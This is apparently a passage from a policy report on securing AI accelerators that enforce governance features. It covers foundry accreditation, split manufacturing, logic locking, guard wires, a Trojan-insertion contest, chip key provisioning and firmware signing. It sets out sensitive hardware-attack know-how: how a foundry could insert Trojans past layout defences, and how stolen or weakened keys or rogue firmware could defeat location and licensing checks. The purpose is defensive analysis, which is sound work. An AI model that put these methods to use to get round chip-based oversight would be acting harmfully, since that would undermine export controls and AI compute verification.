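In July 2020 the Pentagon began moving towards a different method, which it called quantifiable assurance. Commercial plants would make the chips, and the government would check the plants' own production data for signs of tampering.

Modern foundries measure each batch of wafers closely because small deviations ruin yields. Analysts can use the same records to look for security problems. If a batch sat idle for an unexplained day, somebody may have had time to interfere with it. If the plant ran more wafers than the customer ordered, it may be making extra chips. Analysts can also investigate when the machine settings for one customer's batch differ from those for other batches.

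The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a January 2021 deadline for the necessary standards. The Pentagon had wanted the NSA to help lead the work and analyse the threats, but the NSA declined because it could not expand its capacity in time. Congress then ordered the review that Coleman led.

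Her panel disliked the name because it thought people can evaluate assurance from evidence but cannot measure it. It described the older approach as trusting humans and the newer one as trusting data, and wanted both. Accreditation mainly prevents leaks of secrets. The panel said that accreditation relies on good commercial practice to keep the chip intact, without verifying that it does, and that nobody can prove cleared staff have not tampered with the chip.

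The panel also rated how much risk of alteration each stage carries:

| Stage | Does DMEA list it as a service it accredits? | Panel's rating of the risk of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | High |
| Checking the design | Not separately | Medium to high |
| Mask making | Yes | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | Yes | Medium to low |
| Packaging | Yes | High |
| Testing the finished silicon | Yes | High |
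| Configuring and programming | Not separately | High |

If these ratings are right, the Pentagon has spent most of its effort on the safest stages. The panel said so, and advised against making mask and wafer security the priority for new funding. A regulator who moved only wafer production from Tainan to Arizona would make the same mistake.

However, the ratings depend on who the adversary is. The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip at an advanced plant without detection, but the people best placed to detect a change work at the plant. The ratings are therefore reassuring if the adversary is a lone engineer or an outside hacker, but not if a government has ordered the plant's managers to make the change. Some panel members' employers also stood to gain from wider use of commercial plants. The panel included employees of Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft, and Microsoft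 led the pilot project for the new method.

Measured assurance has the same limit, since the foundry supplies the records. A foundry could edit them to hide a change, though it would have to keep thousands of measurements consistent with one another. The method looks more useful against insiders than a clearance does, because it can catch someone the vetting missed.

In the pilot, two defence contractors designed three chips, two for an Intel process and one for GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process. Both foundries handed over the data the government asked for, most of which already existed. Reviewers of the design data found inconsistencies, gaps and some previously unnoticed vulnerabilities. But companies reported by hand and in different formats, the volume of data was daunting, and sharing trade secrets became a major barrier. The review of the manufacturing data was still under way when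 the panel reported in August 2023.

A military GPS receiver chip needed a process that no accredited plant offered, and the Pentagon refused to waive the accreditation rule. The programme's staff proposed other safeguards and argued that the design revealed nothing secret until someone configured the finished chip. It took them more than two years to make it possible to use a commercial foundry. Even then, the design files that reached government reviewers lacked important licensed blocks because their owners had not agreed to share them, so the reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the design. Nvidia also licenses blocks from other companies, so a regulator who demanded its layout and source code could easily receive an incomplete set.

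The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction in force since June 2025, still directs the department's component organizations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can. It now also permits "evidence-based assurance", which treats the use of an accredited supplier as one piece of evidence alongside test results, security features and the handling of licensed design blocks.

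### What a domestic plant can make in 2026

GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* lists the company's trusted plants as those in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. By Glum's 2024 count, DMEA had accredited 81 suppliers but no process finer than 12 nanometres. Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017, used TSMC's 12-nanometre process and had about 21 billion transistors, roughly a quarter as many as an H100. An accredited plant could therefore make something like a V100, which nobody would choose for training a leading model today.

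Intel is the obvious candidate to close the gap. The Secure Enclave programme pays it to set up protected production of advanced chips for military and intelligence use. Fortune (2024) described the programme as secretive, spread over several states including Arizona, and worth up to $3.5 billion. The final figure was up to $3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* identifies the process as 18A, Intel's most advanced in production. Fortune also reported concern in Washington about relying on one company, which had already caused the Pentagon trouble with IBM.

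In July 2026 Intel announced the end of RAMP-C, a five-year programme that prepared defence contractors to use 18A. Some of them now have tested prototypes and can move on to Secure Enclave for volume production. The work has funding, and Intel describes the manufacturing as trusted. But its announcement does not mention DMEA accreditation for 18A, so it is unconfirmed whether 18A has the formal status that the older plants have.

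No leading accelerator is made this way yet. RAMP-C paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on 18A, but Nvidia's later agreement with Intel does not commit Nvidia to having Intel make its chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel's foundry business took in only $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed its first external 18A customer on 18 November without naming it.

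TSMC's Phoenix plant, by contrast, can make a current accelerator, since its 4-nanometre process suits Blackwell. TSMC planned to begin 3-nanometre production there in 2027, so the newer Vera Rubin chips presumably still come from Taiwan. But the plant is not in the trusted programme, and its Taiwanese ownership fails the Five Eyes rule. A proxy board like the one at GlobalFoundries might solve the ownership problem, if TSMC were willing to let American citizens run the plant at arm's length from Taiwan. It is harder to fix the problem of packaging, one of the stages that Coleman's panel rated most at risk, because Phoenix wafers leave American custody for it until Amkor's Arizona site opens.

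The Pentagon can do little to change this by offering orders. The National Academies say that even raising its purchases from 10,000 units to 100,000 would not cover the cost of developing a modern chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in about a year, counting the two compute chips in each package separately. That is 60 times the larger defence order, or about 100,000 wafers at roughly 60 chips per wafer. The National Academies also report that leading chip companies sometimes avoid defence business altogether.

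The Commerce Department has more leverage than the Pentagon because it can refuse to license exports of chips that lack a required feature, without having to buy any chips itself. But some plant would still have to be able to meet the requirement while making millions of chips, and no accredited plant can.

### Which adversaries accreditation removes

In case (a), moving the whole accelerator to an accredited American plant would prevent China from gaining power over the foundry by pressuring or invading Taiwan. It would also make the plant harder to infiltrate. Vetting, audits and custody rules would have made it harder for the TSMC engineers who photographed secret files to do so. But clearances do not stop everyone. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen both held high clearances while spying for Moscow.

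Using an accredited plant would still leave several weak points. Somebody could alter the layout file before it reached the plant, or hide a flaw in a licensed design block, and the plant would then reproduce the flaw on every chip. The regulator trusts Nvidia in this case, but it does not necessarily trust every firm that sells Nvidia a block such as a memory controller. The plant's accreditation also would not protect the chip during server assembly or its years in the owner's hands.

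Glum reports that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. This is limited evidence that accreditation makes chips safer, because ordinary commercial foundries have no publicly confirmed Trojans either.

For case (a), moving production of the whole accelerator to a domestic plant would therefore currently be an expensive way to reduce a risk that Taiwan's and TSMC's own interests already keep fairly small. The regulator would get more for its money by securing the design files, the test floor and the packaging plant. Moving production would make more sense if a Chinese blockade or occupation of Taiwan became likely, but a domestic plant takes years to prepare, so the decision cannot wait until then.

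In case (b), accreditation makes an American plant look worse to Beijing. The US government has vetted the staff and can prosecute them if they reveal classified work, and foreign inspectors cannot enter freely. A conspiracy at a normal company might fail when one participant talks, but a cleared workforce has practice at keeping secrets for the state. Much of the supporting evidence is also secret. The Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022) has a short public summary, but its findings and recommendations are in a classified volume. A Chinese official would reasonably conclude from this that the programme protects American chips from interference by others, but not by the US government.

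The same argument also applies to a Chinese plant. Beijing could certify SMIC's plant in Shanghai, clear its engineers and audit its records, and Washington would learn only that the Chinese state had firm control of the plant. Accreditation conveys the accreditor's trust in the people involved, which does not reassure a rival that distrusts the accreditor.

A neutral plant would help if one existed. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make their most advanced chips in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and China would consider all three places to be on the American side. The US and Chinese governments could also let each other's inspectors watch production, so that each side relies on its own people.

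Case (c) is simpler. Neither Japan nor Brazil can choose the plant that makes Huawei's accelerator, and neither could determine from a Chinese certificate whether the usage records are accurate. Because Huawei also designs the chip, even manufacturing it in a plant that Japan trusted completely would not protect against a weakness in the layout.

### A small security chip on an older process

The accelerator needs the newest process, but the security functions mostly do not. A designer could put the keys, firmware check and message signing on a small separate chip, have an accredited plant make it on a 12-nanometre or older process, and mount it beside an accelerator made by TSMC.

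Production volume is no longer a problem with a separate security chip. Suppose the chip measured 10 square millimetres, which should leave room for hundreds of millions of transistors at 12 nanometres. A standard wafer would then yield roughly 6,000 chips. Six million Blackwell GPUs, at two to a package, make 3 million packages, so one security chip for each package would take about 500 wafers a year, compared with 100,000 for the accelerators themselves. GlobalFoundries could fit in an order of that size.

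No public source gives a price for such a chip, but the sums above allow a rough upper estimate. The $3.1 billion GlobalFoundries contract averages $310 million a year. If the AI industry spent that much each year on security chips alone, it would add about $100 to the cost of each Blackwell package, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Design, board changes and accredited packaging would cost extra. Defense and Munitions reports a five-year defence contract worth up to $190 million to equip a packaging site in Florida, a large sum for one product but a modest one if spread across millions of units.

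Setting up a new classified flow at another plant could cost far more, which is a good reason to use a plant that is already accredited. Coleman's panel had seen estimates from $200 million to $5 billion and found none of them credible without further analysis.

The weakness lies in the connection between the two chips. The accelerator still does the computing, and a foreign foundry still makes it:

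| Feature | What the small chip can protect | What the accelerator's foundry could still alter |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The signing key | The circuit that ties the small chip to one accelerator |
| Offline licensing | The key that checks licences, and the remaining allowance | The circuit that stops the accelerator when the allowance runs out |
| Signed usage records | The signature and the stored log | The counters that supply the numbers |
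| Limits on interconnection | The list of permitted partners | The links that should refuse everyone else |

Location verification benefits most from making the security chip in an accredited domestic plant, because the signing key would never be on a foreign test floor where a thief could copy it. The owner could still unsolder the security chip and leave it in Kuala Lumpur while the accelerator went to Shenzhen, unless the accelerator's own circuitry prevented it from running without the chip. Petrie's licensing design benefits less, since it uses many blocks to avoid relying on one central check that could be bypassed.

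This is still worthwhile in case (a), because key theft by an insider is among the most likely attacks and the small chip deals with it at very little cost to the industry. Someone could still sabotage the accelerator's own circuitry at TSMC, but that is harder to do and leaves physical evidence on every altered chip. The regulator could concentrate its inspections on the few circuits that the security chip controls.

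Beijing would object to an American security chip for the same reasons it would object to an American accelerator, and probably more strongly, because the security chip might be able to switch the accelerator off. Unlike accreditation, an older process would help rivals check the chip for themselves. The chip is small and its features are larger, so each side could open samples and compare them with a published design with much less effort than a whole accelerator would take. More countries can also make such chips, since China, Japan and Singapore all have plants for these processes.

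Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips, and describe devices outside the chip that both sides vet and that designers can optimise for security. The guarantee processor extends this idea by monitoring the accelerator from outside. In cases (b) and (c), then, the reason to choose an older process is that the other side can inspect the result, and which government approved the plant matters much less.

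## Designing the feature so that tampering is harder or shows

A designer can prepare for tampering at any plant that makes the chip. The designer first chooses the security block and the plants, then decides whether to disguise some of the logic, and finally arranges the cells and wires to make the chip harder to alter. Nearly all of these measures protect an honest designer from a dishonest foundry, so they offer Japan or Brazil little in case (c), where the designer is Huawei.

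### An open security block

Reviewers of a security block would prefer one with a public design. OpenTitan, which Google developed with outside partners over seven years, is the first open-source root of trust on the market. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announces that the chipmaker Nuvoton is producing it for Chromebooks and that Google planned to use it in its data centres later that year. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night, covering over 90 percent of its code and functions. Anyone may study the design or have it made at a plant they choose. In case (b), Washington and Beijing could both read the same design files, which neither could do with a proprietary block.

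The German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC has tested finished OpenTitan chips against attackers who hold the chip, such as a dishonest owner, but not for tampering by the foundry. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to extract keys through side channels (physical traces such as power use) and to disrupt the chip with lasers and electromagnetic pulses.

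The Chromebook part is a separate chip, whereas an accelerator usually needs a block inside its own silicon. Caliptra is an open design for such a block and reuses some of OpenTitan's parts. It gives a processor an identity, measures its firmware at start-up and supports attestation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies, which also set its technical direction. In 2023 Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to assess an early version (*Public Report*, 2023). Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the current generation as a complete security subsystem with stronger key management.

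Even a flawless block cannot enforce a rule if the rest of the chip can ignore it. According to a CHIPS Alliance specification, Caliptra's processor runs during start-up, then sits idle until another part of the chip sends it a request. A block like this can sign accurate statements about firmware but have no way to stop the compute units when a licence expires. The accelerator's designer has to build that connection, and the open files do not include it.

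A reviewer needs the circuit description of the accelerator around the block to confirm the connection. They list every way the compute units can start, receive a clock signal or load firmware, and check that each one depends on the block's approval. Debugging ports and factory test modes need the same check because they exist to bypass normal controls. A tester can then give a finished chip an expired licence and see whether it stops. This test would expose a disconnected block, but not a Trojan that bypasses the block only after a rare signal. In case (b), Nvidia would have to show Chinese reviewers part of its proprietary design, so an open block reduces the secrecy problem without removing it.

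### Dividing the work between two plants

Split manufacturing divides production so that no single foundry has the full circuit. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a plant the designer trusts adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees billions of transistors but not all the connections between them, so it would struggle to find the wire that carries the result of a licence check. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on the method in the 2010s.

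Researchers soon found that a foundry can guess many of the missing connections from the positions of the cells, because design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short. The designer can hide more connections by sending the wafers to the second plant earlier, with fewer layers of wiring in place. But the lowest wires are the finest, and the second plant would then have to print them in exact alignment with another company's transistors.

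Splitting production between two plants is close to impossible for a current accelerator. The most advanced process at accredited US plants is 12 nanometres, so they could add only the coarse upper layers to a 4-nanometre Blackwell wafer, after TSMC had already seen most of the local wiring. Each transfer would also add delay, ruined wafers and disputes over which plant was to blame. The second plant could also tamper with the layers it adds, so if the plants were in rival states, both governments would have a chance to interfere with every chip.

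The method makes more sense for a small security chip on an older process, where several plants can print the fine layers. Even there, it prevents only tampering that requires understanding the circuit, so a foundry could still make the chips fail early.

### Locking the logic

Logic locking hides what a circuit does, even from a foundry that can see every gate. The designer inserts extra gates so that the circuit works correctly only with the right secret key. In a simple version, an exclusive-or gate on a wire passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The designer chooses at random whether to invert the signal beforehand, so the correct key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With *k* such gates, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible keys. A trusted party loads the key after manufacture. Until then, the foundry cannot tell whether a 1 in some register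 means the licence is valid or has expired.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses locks to make it harder for a foundry to add logic. The foundry would need empty space between the existing cells, and the software fills that space with locks. On twelve small designs, cells filled 94 to 99 percent of the available area, and power use rose by about 18 percent on average.

They then tried to insert nine Trojans into layouts protected with each of two types of lock. The first type made insertion harder in seven of the nine cases and, by their own threshold for excessive rule violations, impractical in four. The second made it harder in eight and impractical in six. They also tested whether a machine-learning program could recover the keys. On most designs, about half of the bits it guessed were correct, which is no better than chance, compared with 69 to 98 percent for an earlier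 locking scheme.

These tests assume that the foundry has no working, unlocked chip to study, because it has to insert the Trojan before any chip exists. That assumption is reasonable for a single batch, but Nvidia's chips stay in production much longer, so a foundry could buy an unlocked accelerator, use it to work out the key, and alter the masks for later batches.

The key must also be stored in memory that nobody can read or tamper with. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) notes that such memory is hard to obtain and adds cost and complexity. For an accelerator, the suspect foundry would probably make this memory too. Locking therefore gives the regulator in case (a) one more secret to guard. In case (b) it could do harm, because Beijing would fear a chip whose function depends on an undisclosed key.

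### Leaving no room for extra logic

A designer can fill space with less overhead than locks require by packing the cells more tightly. Design software arranges standard cells in rows of small slots called placement sites. In a typical layout, cells occupy only 60 to 70 percent of the sites because the wires need room. Designers usually put filler cells in the gaps, but these perform no logic, so a foundry can remove them and use the space without breaking anything.

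Eslami and colleagues start from an already compact layout and look for any group of 20 or more adjoining empty sites. Their software moves the cells at the edges of the gap sideways, one site at a time, and if that fails, it moves some of them up or down a row. The empty sites remain, but scattered in pieces too small for the smallest published Trojan of this kind.

On twelve test designs, the software removed every such gap and left the cells filling 94 to 98 percent of the sites. A combined measure of power, speed and area worsened by only 0.13 percent on average. By comparison, they report that one earlier method increased power by 2 to 14 percent and another by up to 18 percent. The software also worked on an array of 64 small processors with 360,000 cells. They say it can handle hundreds of millions of cells, but the array is the largest design they report testing.

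### Scoring a layout's exposure

A designer who has packed a layout still needs to know how many openings are left. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, built a tool called ICAS that counts them. The user supplies the layout, marks the wires that matter for security and lists the Trojans to consider. ICAS then takes three measurements:

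- **Trigger space** is the size of each group of adjoining sites that are empty or hold only filler.
- **Net blockage** is the share of a critical wire's surface that other wires or components cover. The four sides in the wire's own layer count for two-thirds of the score, and the top and bottom for one-third.
- **Route distance** is the distance from each open space to the exposed part of a critical wire, compared with the average length of wires on the chip.

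A space and a critical wire together count as a possible attack if the Trojan fits in the space and the wire is not fully blocked. If the Trojan has to keep up with the chip's clock, the connection between the space and the wire must also be no more than three standard deviations longer than the average wire.

Suppose a processor has two critical wires. Other wires cover the first one completely, so it offers no way in. On the second, they cover 90 percent of the sides and 60 percent of the top and bottom, so its blockage is ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80 percent, and a Trojan could attach to it. The layout has three open spaces. The invented example below uses the real sizes of three published Trojans, two of them versions of a design called A2:

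| Open space | Distance above the average wire length | Analog A2: 20 sites, timing unimportant | Privilege Trojan: 342 sites, timing matters | Digital A2: 1,444 sites, timing matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sites | 1 standard deviation | Possible | Too big | Too big |
| 400 sites | 2 standard deviations | Possible | Possible | Too big |
| 1,600 sites | 5 standard deviations | Possible | Too far | Too far |

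ICAS would report four possible attacks. Filling the 400-site space would remove two of them, but covering the rest of the second wire would remove all four. The example shows why Trippel and colleagues recommend crowding the critical wires as well as filling the space between cells.

They scored more than 60 real layouts, 60 of which were versions of one processor with different densities and speeds. Raising the density helped, but even layouts with a target density of 90 percent kept some large open spaces. Filling the sites nearest to the critical logic first reduced the number of possible attacks but did not eliminate them. Each analysis took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes, so a designer could easily run one after every revision.

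Eslami and colleagues and the organisers of the 7-nanometre contest described below keep ICAS's danger threshold of 20 adjoining sites, which comes from the analog A2 Trojan. The contest's organisers object that ICAS only estimates timing from distance and assumes that an attacker will use existing gaps instead of moving cells to make new ones. A score of zero therefore means that an attacker could not easily insert the listed Trojans. The score also doesn't cover attacks that add no logic, such as the replaced cells in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, which are hard to find even after manufacture.

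### Guarding the critical wires

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes software that surrounds each critical wire with guard wires that have no other function, so a Trojan has nowhere to attach. Tampering with the guards would be detectable. A simple electrical test would find a cut guard wire, and if the foundry moved a whole set elsewhere, the guards would no longer pick up faint signals from the wire they should be shielding.

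The hardest change to detect is a small detour in one guard wire that exposes the critical wire beneath. A tester looks for it by sending a fast pulse down the guard wire and timing the reflections, which show the wire's length and the position of its bends. In the 45-nanometre process that Trippel and colleagues used, the smallest detour adds 0.28 micrometres. The pulse covers that distance in less than 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), which is less than the 2.6-femtosecond error of the best instruments. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error, and Trippel and colleagues calculate that 14 measurements are enough for 95 percent confidence and 24 for 99 percent.

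In tests on a processor's privilege setting, a signal-processing circuit's "ready" signal and the key wires of an encryption circuit, the guards covered every exposed surface of each. They increased power use and reduced speed by about 1 percent. Filling 95 percent of the placement sites in the same circuits still left openings for an attack.

The evidence for detection is weaker than the evidence for coverage, because Trippel and colleagues simulated the pulse test rather than running it on a manufactured chip. The test would also be harder on a modern accelerator. The finest wires on a leading process are spaced about 30 nanometres apart, compared with 140 in their test, so the smallest detour would be just over a fifth as long. With the same instrument, a tester would need roughly twenty times as many measurements. Such thin wires also have high resistance, which blurs the pulse. Trippel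 and colleagues expect instruments to improve as transistors shrink, but somebody would have to demonstrate the test on a manufactured chip before a regulator relied on it.

Guard wires suit designs with only a few critical wires. Trippel and colleagues say their guard-wire method is a poor strategy if every wire needs protection.

### The 7-nanometre contest

The people who designed most of these defences also chose the tests. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which separate teams defended and attacked the same layouts. Fourteen defending teams registered, but only four got through the qualifying round in February 2023. Those four had 23 designers in total, who spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the work. The attackers were three specialists in chip design and hardware security, who spent about 1,080 hours.

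The organisers provided six encryption and hashing circuits, ranging from about 10,000 to 264,000 cells. They used commercial design software and a freely available model of a 7-nanometre process, which resembles a commercial one but which no foundry runs. The defenders could rearrange each layout as they liked, within strict rules:

- The circuit had to do the same job as before and keep all of its sensitive registers.
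- It had to meet its timing limits and break none of the geometric rules that make a chip manufacturable.
- Neither side could use fillers or spare cells, which would have made both defence and attack too easy.

The rules were hard to satisfy, and the organisers counted 247 valid submissions and 250 invalid ones. The teams shrank the layouts, tuned the design software, filled gaps with working components and shifted cells to break up the remaining gaps. One team used logic locking.

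The attackers' software tried to add six Trojans to every valid layout. Each of the six circuits had its own set, making 36 Trojans in all. Some leaked secrets, some corrupted results and some wasted power. Each increased the number of cells by less than 0.5 percent. Of the software's three settings, the most cautious left the existing circuit alone, and the most aggressive could rearrange it to make room.

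The organisers graded each attempt to insert a Trojan on a scale from 0, if the software could not place it, to between 25 and 27, if the altered layout broke no rules. Higher grades worsened the defending team's final score, where lower was better. Half of that score measured security, combining these grades with the space and wiring room left in the layout, and the other half measured the effect on power, area and speed. The teams, labelled A to D, finished in the order B, C, A, D.

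All four teams made most layouts safer without making them worse as products, and most attacks either failed or broke manufacturing rules. But no team kept out every Trojan. On the aggressive setting, the software could place all 36 Trojans in every team's layouts, though usually with violations left to fix. Team B removed every gap of 20 or more sites from one particularly open circuit, but the attackers still added a data-leaking Trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to think that a sufficiently full layout keeps Trojans out.

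After the contest, the attackers improved their software and returned to the final layouts of the top three teams:

| Result for 36 Trojans in three teams' layouts (108 attempts) | Contest software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with no violations | 1 | 18 |
| Attempts that broke manufacturing rules | 96 | 90 |
| Estimated share that could succeed after repairs by hand | 45% | 84% |

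The 84 percent is partly a projection. Of the 108 attempted insertions, 18 were clean and 90 broke manufacturing rules. The attackers repaired some of those 90 layouts by hand and judged that they could fix about 81 percent of the 90, or 73, which would bring the total to 91. Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes, so a foundry engineer could fit one into a normal production schedule.

The attackers had some advantages that a real foundry might lack. The organisers told them which registers were sensitive and what the timing limits were, while TSMC would have to work these out from an accelerator's geometry. They also improved their software for months while the defences stayed fixed. The defenders spent far more hours in total than the attackers, but each defending team averaged only about 810 and might have narrowed the gap with more time. Knechtel and colleagues still see a lasting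 imbalance, because a defender has to protect nearly the whole layout against an attacker who needs just one opening.

The contest also used only layout files, not manufactured chips, so it did not test whether an inspection of the finished chips would have found the changes. The attackers did not design their Trojans to be hard to find, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests after manufacture might expose some of them. The results are strong evidence that a good layout cannot keep a foundry from adding logic, but they do not show that the added logic would go undetected.

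A dense layout may still help the examiner. To fit a Trojan into one, a foundry has to shift or resize other cells, and each of them then differs from the layout file, whereas in a loose layout it can put the Trojan in an empty corner and leave everything else alone. No one appears to have measured how much easier this makes detection, but easier detection is probably the best reason to choose a dense layout if the regulator intends to open some of the chips.

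### What suits an accelerator and what suits its security block

The largest accelerators fill the reticle, the biggest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, at a little over 800 square millimetres. That size rules out most of these measures for the chip as a whole:

| Measure | Whole accelerator | Security block |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | No: the compute circuits are the company's main trade secrets | Yes: OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist |
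| Split manufacturing | No: no trusted plant can add the fine wiring | Only as a separate chip on an older process |
| Logic locking | No: too much extra power | Possible, if someone can protect the key |
| Dense layout | Worthwhile where it costs almost nothing | Yes, with attacks on the layout before production |
| Guard wires | Only on the few wires that carry the block's decisions | Yes, once somebody has shown the pulse test on silicon |

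An H100 server module can draw 700 watts, so an 18 percent increase from locking would add 126 watts to every accelerator. If the security block uses 1 percent of the chip's power, locking only that block would add just over one watt. Even if cells filled 98 percent of an H100, the small gaps scattered between them would have room for more than a billion transistors in total. A security block is much closer in size to the circuits in the contest, and its designer can afford to hire a team to attack the layout before sending it to the foundry. Knechtel and colleagues recommend this for any sensitive chip and have published their tools.

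The foundry could still alter the circuits that act on the block's decisions, so the designer should extend the dense layout and guard wires to the lines that carry those decisions and to the switches at the far end that stop the compute units. A line that crosses a large chip also passes through many small amplifying cells, and guard wires cannot stop a foundry from replacing one of those cells with a faulty copy. The designer should therefore keep the lines short and few, and give the examiner their exact positions.

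## Keeping the chip's secret keys out of the manufacturer's hands

Even if a foundry builds the security block as designed, a smuggler with a copy of the block's signing key can still beat the location check. *ZTEE*, an essay from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, argues that inspection can reveal a hardware Trojan because it is physical, but a compromised key may leave no mark on the chip. A verifier therefore has to ask how the key got into the chip and who could have read it on the way.

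### How a chip gets its key

The simplest method is injection, in which a computer at the test house generates a random key and the tester burns it into the chip's fuses during wafer test or after packaging. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) explains that factories like this method because they can make sure the key is properly random and can prepare keys in advance, so that key generation never holds up the production line. But the key may be exposed to the factory's staff and equipment. Chips are also least locked down on the test floor. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a chip's debugging access is open during the same stage in which the factory injects its secret.

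OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a more careful version that doesn't rely on the foundry or the test house to keep secrets. The designer puts a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for storing keys, on the test floor. Each chip generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the module. The module encrypts the chip's permanent secrets so that only that chip can decrypt them, and the tester passes them to the chip without being able to read them.

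The weak point is the chip's first message, because the module must verify that it comes from a real chip and not a laptop wired into the tester. The chip proves this with a code computed from a secret it shares with the module. OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the test house will not collude to attack this step. That assumption is reasonable in case (a) if TSMC and the test house are separate companies, but in case (c) the Chinese state could direct both.

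A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives the chip a key that nobody has to write into it. Transistors that should be identical differ slightly, so, for example, a memory cell may tend to settle at 0 or at 1 when the power comes on. The chip reads many such differences and corrects any reading errors so that it gets the same key each time. Flashbots argues that no foundry is precise enough to make two chips with the same PUF, and that opening a suitably designed chip would destroy the key.

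Someone with access to a chip's test ports might read its secret key before the ports close. Some suppliers share such secrets on purpose. Richardson describes chip suppliers that give each chip a unique secret, sometimes based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), and send the device maker a copy, often by courier, so that the device maker can compute the keys itself.

A foundry could also alter the doping so that the transistors vary less. If this left only 40 unpredictable bits in a 256-bit key, an accomplice could try all 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities, about a trillion, on ordinary computers. A verifier could check sample chips for duplicate keys, but would probably have to read the keys of more than a million chips to find one.

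The third method is to have the chip generate its key after delivery, using a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. The foundry and the test house cannot copy the key because it does not exist while they have the chip. Flashbots favours combining this method with a PUF, so that a thief would have to obtain two keys.

The verifier can also test the generator's output, although this catches faults more reliably than sabotage. A rigged generator could encrypt a counter with a key the foundry knows, and its output would pass any ordinary test for randomness. But the rigged circuit would be on the chip, where an examiner could find it. This is the best reason to prefer generating keys on the chip. If the key is injected instead, the verifier must rely on logs and audits, which cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

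### Who certifies the key

The verifier also needs to know that a key belongs to a real accelerator. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip. In Caliptra, the open security block, these form a chain:

1. The vendor sets up a signing authority for the factory, with its own key in a hardware security module.
2. That authority signs a birth certificate for each chip's first key.
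3. The chip uses its first key to certify a second one, which also depends on secret bits added after delivery.
4. The second key certifies further keys tied to the firmware that the chip has loaded.

A verifier follows the signatures back to the vendor. The factory's signing authority is a more valuable target than any one chip, because its key could certify any number of fakes. Even without stealing that key, CHIPS Alliance warns, someone positioned between the chip and the authority could submit their own key and receive a genuine certificate for it. The alliance's specification leaves security on the factory floor to the vendor.

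Vendors commonly keep their most important signing key offline. Richardson describes splitting such a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five trusted employees can use it together but two cannot.

Washington and Beijing could go further in case (b) by each certifying every chip and accepting only those with both certificates. Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* describes a similar commercial arrangement, in which certificates owned by Google and by the hardware's manufacturer both sign the statements from Google's key-storage modules. Bushell-Embling (2026) reported in *DigiCert extending PKI to confidential computing* that Google is also bringing in an outside company, DigiCert, to attest to its confidential-computing systems.

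Requiring two signers prevents either one from certifying a fake chip alone. It does not help if someone has copied a real chip's key, because both certificates then work for the copy. The signers also have to be independent. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, notes that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, but that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips.

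### Who signs the firmware

Anyone who controls a chip's firmware can use the chip's secret key without copying it, if the chip signs whatever the firmware sends it. The designer normally approves firmware by signing it, so Nvidia, or anyone who stole its firmware-signing key, could release a version that used a genuine chip key to sign false location reports. Richardson cites a 2023 leak in which a ransomware group published firmware-signing keys stolen from the computer maker MSI.

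Caliptra provides two defences. First, its own firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the chip's owner, and the vendor can build the chip so that fuses determine which owner key it accepts. Second, the keys available to firmware depend on the firmware's fingerprint, so a new version gets a new key and a certificate that reveals the change. A verifier would notice an unfamiliar version if it had its own list of approved fingerprints, but if it took the list from Nvidia, it would accept any version Nvidia had listed.

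If the chip's designer is on the other side, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce the approved fingerprints together, by emulating a correct start-up on hardware that keeps the private code hidden. They also think the two sides need a way to revoke keys if the designer abuses its power to sign updates.

For a governance feature, the second signature should come from the verifier rather than the owner, because the feature restricts the owner. In case (b), this would give each government a veto over updates to the other's chips, including urgent security fixes. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how quickly each must review an update.

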